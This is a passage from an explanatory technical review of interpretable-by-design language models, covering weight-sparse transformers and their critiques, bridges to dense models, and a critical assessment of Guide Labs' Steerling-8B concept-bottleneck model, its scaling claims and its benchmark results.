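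The researchers see other ways to save compute. Many neurons go dead during training and waste it. The optimiser, which sets the size of each adjustment, stores extra numbers for every weight, including those set to zero. Starting with a dense model would take a very large amount of compute at a larger scale, but some tests that made the model sparse much faster ended with a similar loss. The researchers wrote some faster routines but didn't redesign their training program to use them, because they wanted to be able to change their experiments quickly.

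"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" concludes that sparse networks of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. Even a chip built for sparse models would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place, which leaves less room for arithmetic. In a LessWrong post with the same title, the lead author (leogao 2025) doubts that anyone will ever use the method to pretrain frontier models. He hopes instead to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so a sparse model that matched it would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the present ratio, which is less than Grok 4's training run. Better dense training methods since 2020 might reduce that figure.

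### Circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit can perform a task even if the full model doesn't use that circuit. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

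Drori then pruned a model on a nonsense task, in which it had to predict "is" for a male name and "when" for a female name. The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore partly build a circuit through the selection of nodes to remove, instead of finding one already in the model.

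Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name. A circuit could therefore match the first name's gender, which is correct, or choose the opposite of the second name's, which gives the same answer in these sentences. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have used the correct rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss, but many of these found only the wrong rule.

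These results weaken the 16-fold comparison, because nobody knows how large the circuits would be if pruning had to find the model's real method. Drori replaced removed nodes with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which he thinks might give more faithful circuits. But even with averages, choosing between "he" and "she" took about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues also say that their circuits don't pass the strictest available test, which replaces supposedly irrelevant values with ones from other inputs. The bracket circuit has better support than most, because it correctly predicted mistakes by the full model. Drori says his results show a flaw in the pruning method and reveal little about whether sparse training is promising.

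### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied when each weight matters across the whole training distribution, which avoided the need for pruning. They set one weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed. They then used a language model to generate short rules from those passages for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

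To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. If the loss with the weight is L₀, the loss without it is L₁, and the loss after this partial restoration is L₂, then

recovery = 1 − (L₂ − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀)

A rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovers no more than 25%. The rule must also apply to at most half of all tokens, because a rule that always applied would recover the whole effect. The table shows what share of the nonzero weights in the feed-forward steps had rules that passed on new text. The stricter test used ten more samples of text and required a reliably high average.

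| Model | One new sample | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models share an architecture, so they are the fairest pair to compare. On the stricter test, nonzero weights passed about six times as often in the sparse model as in the dense one. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed. The percentages changed by up to 30 points when the researchers used a different language model to write the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

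This method can also show details that a label for a whole neuron leaves out. One neuron in OpenAI's model seems to detect digits. It has nine nonzero incoming weights, and different weights matter depending on whether a number has one, two or three digits.

Most weights in the sparse models still failed the test. Some may have a clear role that the rules can't express, because the rules use only nearby tokens and can't capture, for example, that a phrase refers to a person. Even when a weight passes, its rule explains only when the weight matters, not what it does. Still, this is stricter evidence than a circuit for one task, since each rule has to work on any text like the model's training data.

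### Bridges to an existing model

Companies already have capable dense models, so Gao and colleagues tried to use a sparse model to explain one. They trained the sparse model alongside a finished dense model with the same number of layers, and added a bridge at each layer to translate between the two models' internal values. Training rewarded accurate translations. It also combined the early layers of one model with the later layers of the other, and rewarded these hybrids for matching the dense model's output.

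A researcher can then change a readable part of the sparse model and translate that change into the dense one. In one test, the researchers gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They calculated how the sparse model's channel for the type of mark would have to change to indicate a single mark, and sent that change through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon.

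Both tests used 4-layer models and nodes the researchers picked by hand. A bridge also still requires the extra compute to train a sparse model. The researchers suggest reducing that compute by training the sparse model only on a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception.

### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, started from the smallest version of GPT-2, a dense model that was already trained. They replaced each table of attention and feed-forward weights with the product of two sparse tables, then trained the remaining weights a little more. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model with the same number of nonzero weights that they trained from scratch using a version of OpenAI's method. Their method used 21 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's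 original training, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion. Its circuits were about as small as the other model's on two of four tasks and worked better on the other two. But only about 68% of its weights were zero, a far smaller share than in OpenAI's sparsest models.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) also starts from a finished model, but fine-tunes it so that its attention steps connect fewer tokens.

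Another approach limits how many neurons can be active instead of how many weights can be nonzero. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward step could be active for any token. A language model described each of 100 neurons from the text that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to other passages. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as that dense model, so its overhead for interpretability was much lower than that of OpenAI's models. However, it had only five layers and was trained on simple children's stories, and its attention steps were still dense. Gao and colleagues found that some limit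 on activity helped their models too, but too strict a limit worsened the trade-off between capability and interpretability.

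## Steerling-8B: a language model trained with named concepts

In February 2026 the AI company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The company named more than 33,000 concepts before training, then trained the model to build its predictions partly from them. A participant in the 1a3orn discussion had suggested a similar approach in 2023. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, had to find and label the circuits in their sparse models after training. Those models also needed 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute.

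The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), claims that the concepts add a small overhead that doesn't grow with scale, and that the model becomes easier to understand as it grows. If both claims are true, interpretable training can match ordinary training with nearly the same compute. The overhead does seem far lower than that of weight sparsity, but the experiments cover too narrow a range to show whether it grows with scale, and the concepts explain less of the model than the claims suggest.

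### Concept bottlenecks

In 2020, Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model for classifying images. Each number in one of its layers stands for a concept that people have named. In a bird classifier, the numbers might be the probabilities that the bird has red wings or a hooked beak. The model then predicts the species from a weighted sum of these numbers. A user can see which concepts led to the answer and correct any that are wrong. To train the model, developers need the right answer for each picture and a list of the concepts in it.

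The model loses any information its concepts don't cover. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) noted that such models often did worse than black-box models and relied on people to write the concepts. They had GPT-3 write the concepts instead and reported accuracy similar to or better than a black-box model's.

Language modelling is harder than classifying birds, because a language model chooses among about 100,000 tokens and no list of concepts covers everything people write. Steerling fills the gaps in its list the way Ismail and colleagues did for other generative models in 2024, by adding unlabelled concepts that learn to represent what the labelled ones miss.

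### Labelling the training text

Madsen and colleagues needed concept labels for over a trillion tokens, so they built a system called Atlas to produce them:

1. A language model with 24 billion parameters read 44 million short passages and tagged each with its subject, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. A program grouped similar tags and removed poor groups and duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts, each with a name and a description.
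3. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts, then labelled about 11 billion passages.

The last step took about 2% as much compute as training Steerling. The smaller model has about 600 million parameters and processed 1.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 2 × (6 × 10⁸) × (1.5 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

To check the names, the researchers showed people the words most typical of a concept and asked them to rate possible names from 1 to 5, without saying where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72. This was a pilot study on a sample, so it doesn't show that every concept is well named. It was also done before any model had been trained to use the names.

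### Splitting a token's score

In an ordinary transformer, the vector from the last layer goes straight to the output table, which gives every token a score. Steerling first splits this vector, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of the vectors for labelled concepts, and u is the same kind of sum for 101,196 unlabelled concepts. The residual, ε, is what is left over. Small networks take h as input and estimate how strongly each concept is present, from 0 to 1, and these estimates are the weights. For each token, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest labelled concepts and the 128 strongest unlabelled ones.

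The output table only multiplies and adds, so a token's score splits the same way the vector does. Suppose h has only two numbers, (1.3, 0.6), and the table's row for "oven" is (2, 1). The score for "oven" is 2 × 1.3 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.2.

| Part | Strength | Concept's vector | Share of h | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cooking" | 0.8 | (1, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.4) | 2.0 |
| "Home repair" | 0.1 | (1, −1) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 |
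| An unlabelled concept | 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.8 |
| Residual | – | – | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 |
| Total | – | – | (1.3, 0.6) | 3.2 |

"Cooking" contributes most of the score. Setting its strength to zero and leaving the other parts unchanged would lower the score by exactly 2.0.

However, the split is exact only because the residual contains whatever the concepts leave out. Even if "cooking" had a random vector, the residual would make up the difference and the parts would still add up to 3.2. The split is informative only if the residual is small and the concepts match their names, and both depend on training.

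### Training the concepts to carry the prediction

Madsen and colleagues added three terms to the usual loss. The first rewards the model for detecting the concepts that Atlas assigned to a passage. Atlas labels whole passages and not single tokens, so the training program calculates the chance that a concept appears at least once. If the model gives a concept strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at three tokens, that chance is

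1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.64

The second term trains the unlabelled concepts to capture information the labelled ones miss, which shrinks the residual. The third discourages the unlabelled concepts from repeating information in the labelled ones. The program also removes the residual at random during training, so the model can't depend on it too heavily.

Early in training, the program often replaces the model's estimated concept strengths with the labels from Atlas, partly to prevent leakage. Leakage occurs when a concept's strength carries information that isn't part of the concept's name. In the researchers' example, a concept called "sports" also encodes gender. A reader would then misunderstand the split even though it would still be exact.

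Steerling is also a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills in the one it is most confident about first, rather than writing strictly from left to right. Because it was trained on text containing blanks, researchers can use a blank as a neutral baseline when measuring how much each word of a prompt affected the answer. The concepts don't require this design, and the researchers also tested them on ordinary next-token models.

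### The scaling experiment

Madsen and colleagues trained both kinds of model with and without concepts, which gave four families. For each family, they chose four compute budgets, tried several model sizes at each, and fitted a curve to the lowest losses. The compute includes the arithmetic for the concepts.

| Family | Compute (FLOP) | Loss exponent | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.060 | 1.86 |
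| Next-token with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.070 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.053 | 2.66 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.072 | 1.94 |

The ordinary models cover only a 17-fold range of compute and the models with concepts a 31-fold range, although the researchers describe the comparison as spanning three orders of magnitude. The two ranges overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP. Steerling, at 7.6 × 10²² FLOP, extends the range for models with concepts much further, but the researchers compared it with other groups' models, not with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data.

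The company's summary, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), says that the models with and without concepts improve at the same slope, with a small constant gap. The exponents in the table don't agree. They differ by more than their 90% confidence intervals in both pairs, and the models with concepts improve faster. The technical report itself describes a fixed shift in the exponents, which is a different claim. For the next-token models, the ratio of the two losses changes with compute, C, as

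loss with concepts / loss without ∝ C^(−0.070) / C^(−0.060) = C^(−0.010)

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers the ratio by 2.3%. For the diffusion models, it falls by 4.3%.

Madsen and colleagues show the losses only in charts, so the exponents show how the gap changes with compute but not how large it is. If concepts raised a next-token model's loss by 5% at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the increase would be 2.6% at 10²⁰ and 0.3% at 10²¹, and by 10²² the model with concepts would have a lower loss than the ordinary one.

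The researchers explain why that is too good to be true. Models of every size have the same library of concepts, which makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model, 12% in one with 1.5 billion parameters and 4% in Steerling. The smallest models can't make good use of so many concepts, so their losses are unusually high. As the models grow, this handicap shrinks and the loss falls faster than it otherwise would.

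This is a reasonable explanation, but it also undermines the claim of a fixed penalty. If the smallest models distort the exponents, the experiment can't show whether the underlying gap is constant, shrinking or slowly growing. The estimated floors have the same problem. The floor should depend on the text, not the model, yet adding concepts appears to lower it from 1.86 to 1.19. A fairer test would use a smaller library for smaller models, or leave the smallest models out.

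A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in training compute. On the curve for ordinary next-token models, a 1% higher loss is equivalent to training with about 15% less compute, and a 5% higher loss to training with less than half the compute.

The researchers also used the small diffusion models with concepts to forecast Steerling's loss. They predicted 2.61, and the result was 2.72. This forecast was much closer than the 2.25 they got by extending a straight line, but the reducible loss, the part above a floor of 1.94, was still 16% larger than predicted. The forecast shows that developers can roughly plan a model of this kind, but it doesn't measure how much the concepts worsen its performance.

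### Four measures of interpretability

Madsen and colleagues tracked four measures in the models with concepts, and all four improved with compute. Compute alone explained 49% to 75% of the variation between models (R²). A second formula, which uses parameters and tokens separately, explained 62% to 94%. Larger models were better at detecting concepts, while training on more text mostly improved the match between concepts and their names.

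| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from parameters and tokens | Steerling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of labelled and unlabelled concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of scores from concepts | 91.5% | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| Match between a concept's name and its words (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

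The researchers' claim that Steerling did better than forecast on overlap is true for the forecast from compute, but not for the forecast from the second formula, which fitted the small models better. Steerling's overlap is two and a half times what the second formula predicted.

The detection error is less impressive than it looks because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If 15 were present, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would have an error of only about 0.004. Guide Labs' earlier announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), includes a more useful figure, an AUC of 96.2%. This means that, given one passage with a concept and one without it, the model gives the concept a higher strength in the first about 96% of the time.

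The share of scores from concepts is easy to misread because it includes unlabelled concepts. In the "oven" example it would be 91%, although the labelled concepts supply only 66% of the score. The measure also adds up the sizes of contributions regardless of sign. If the labelled concepts added 5 to a score, the unlabelled ones subtracted 5 and the residual added 1, the share would be 10/11, or 91%, even though the concepts' contributions cancel out and the final score of 1 equals the residual's contribution.

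For the last measure, a language model rates how well a concept's name matches the tokens that the concept's vector raises most. A 3 means that some tokens fit and many don't, and a 4 means that most fit.

These measures require labelled concepts, which an ordinary model doesn't have. The results show that the concept layer works better in larger models, but not that the rest of the network becomes easier to understand.

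### What went wrong in training

Steerling's main training run took 21 days on 320 Nvidia A100 chips and covered 1.2 trillion tokens. The typical share of blanked-out tokens rose gradually from 20% to 80%, an approach that had worked slightly better in a small test than choosing the share at random. In the full run, the MMLU score peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter to 29.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers think the score fell because the blanking left the model too little text to work from.

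In the last third of the run, the labelled and unlabelled concepts also began to overlap. The model was relying less on Atlas's labels and more on its own concept estimates, while most of the text was blank. The small tests hadn't shown this problem either, so scaling curves alone aren't enough to plan such a model.

The most revealing failure was in steering, which means adding a concept's vector inside the network to make the model write about that concept. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge experiment was the same kind of test. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2 for how clearly the concept appeared and how good the writing was.

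| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering after the main run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main run, steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but it damaged the writing. It often didn't work with less common concepts, and roughly a third of them never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. The model had learned to use the vectors after its last layer, but training hadn't taught the earlier layers to respond to them.

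Madsen and colleagues then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens in a stage called mid-training. They varied the share of blanks at random, added more mathematics and code, and also began penalizing the residual for repeating information in the labelled concepts. The model's MMLU score rose to 46.4%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 14.0% to 44.4%. Overlap fell from 1.91 to 1.55 but rose to 2.86 when they later trained the model to follow instructions.

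They also trained the model directly on steering. It learned to detect a concept when they added its vector, and to favour words typical of that concept. This improved the results, but the combined score was still no higher than the earlier version's score with a prompt. Because the model had been trained to respond to the labels, successful steering is weaker evidence that the vectors already represented the concepts they were named after.

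### Comparing Steerling with its peers

Madsen and colleagues compared the finished model with six open models of similar size. The table gives the average score on all seven benchmarks and the average without the two mathematics tests. The compute figures are the company's estimates.

| Model | Compute, relative to Steerling | All seven tests | Without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
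| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

The six other models average 57.8, and Steerling scores about 11% below that, close to the 10% gap that the researchers report. But it scores 23% below OLMo 2, which used about four times as much compute. It beats LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek 7B only because of the mathematics tests, and it comes last if they are left out.

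Steerling's lead in mathematics probably comes from its data. Before mid-training, its GSM8K score was 14.0%, close to LLaMA 2's 13.1% and DeepSeek 7B's 17.4%. The rest of its training text was also better than what developers had in 2023, when Meta released LLaMA 2. Most of it came from Nemotron-CC-HQ, a filtered collection of web pages in which nearly half the tokens are questions and answers that a language model wrote from the pages. The researchers chose it because it gave the best benchmark results of any public dataset of its size.

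Steerling's comparison with LLaMA 2 looks less favourable after accounting for progress in training methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that this progress cuts the compute needed for the same performance threefold each year. At that rate, a model released two and a half years after LLaMA 2 should need about a fifteenth of its compute to match it, but Steerling used about half. The concepts may explain some of the gap, but so may the diffusion design and the mistakes in the main run.

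LLaDA is the closest comparison because it is also a diffusion model. With about twice the compute, it scored 65.9% on MMLU, against Steerling's 46.4%. Its training data was also different, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts either. The gap is wider among versions trained to follow instructions, where Steerling averaged 33.6% on six tests and five similar models averaged 45.4%.

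### What stays opaque

Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* overstates the role of the concept layer when it describes it as a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts," because predictions also draw on unlabelled concepts and the residual. Some of the unlabelled concepts are understandable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model developed concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. But researchers had to work out what these concepts meant after training, which is post hoc interpretability.

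Guide Labs ran two tests of how much the model needs the residual. It reported that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without a residual, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for a model with one. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance. The team decided to keep the residual. Neither test also removed the unlabelled concepts, so neither measured how well the model could perform with named concepts alone.

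The larger gap is in the 32 transformer layers, which contain nearly all the parameters. They produce the vector h, and the concept layer only describes it. In one of the company's examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The model advises against it, and the concepts behind the answer include "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". These concepts identify the answer's topics, but they would fit the opposite advice equally well. The reasoning behind the advice happened in the transformer layers, where nothing is labeled. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model, and they acknowledge that their concepts mostly describe topics.

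Steerling-8B's researchers claim that its concept layer avoids superposition because each concept has its own vector. However, the layer has 134,928 concepts and only 4,096 dimensions, about 33 concepts per dimension, so the vectors have to overlap. The design is still an improvement because researchers know which vector represents each concept and don't have to search for it. But the overlap causes side effects. Subtracting the vector for academic publishing made unrelated tokens such as "breakpoints" more likely, so the researchers had to add a rule that stopped any token's score from rising.

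Guide Labs also chose the measures it uses to judge the model, and it has built a commercial product, Clarity, around the model. In the forum discussion *Steerling-8B*, one participant warned that training a model to score well on an interpretability measure could make it look interpretable even if the named concepts don't affect its decisions. The split of the final scores partly addresses this concern, because changing a concept's strength at that stage does change the output. The warning still applies to earlier layers, which could reach a decision in some other way and then activate concepts that fit it. The SoLU models had a similar weakness, since they had features hidden where the readability test didn't detect them.

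Outside researchers can download and test the model. Repeating the scaling experiment is harder, because Guide Labs released code for running the model but not for training it. The most useful independent test would be to train two 8-billion-parameter models on the same data, one with concepts and one without.

### Other language models built to be interpretable

Steerling has far more concepts than earlier models of its kind. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes models that classify and generate text, and reports that the classifiers were about as accurate as black-box models and sometimes more accurate. But the models used a short list of concepts for each task, such as sport and business for sorting news articles. Such lists work for narrow tasks, as Rudin's risk scores do, but they provide little evidence of what covering language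 in general would require.

*Concept Layers* (2025) adds layers to an existing model instead of training a new one. These layers convert the model's vectors into named concepts, which a program picks from an ontology (an organised catalogue of ideas). The layers can go anywhere in the network, so in principle they could label intermediate steps, which Steerling doesn't do.

Madsen and colleagues' 2026 model PRISM uses examples instead of concepts. It builds each prediction from a small number of learned prototypes, each corresponding to a group of similar passages in the training data, so a reader can see which passages a prediction draws on. Steerling can also show related training text, but it finds that text through a separate similarity search, and the researchers say the results don't show what caused the answer. PRISM is much smaller than Steerling, so it also doesn't show how such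 a design would perform at the scale of a leading model.
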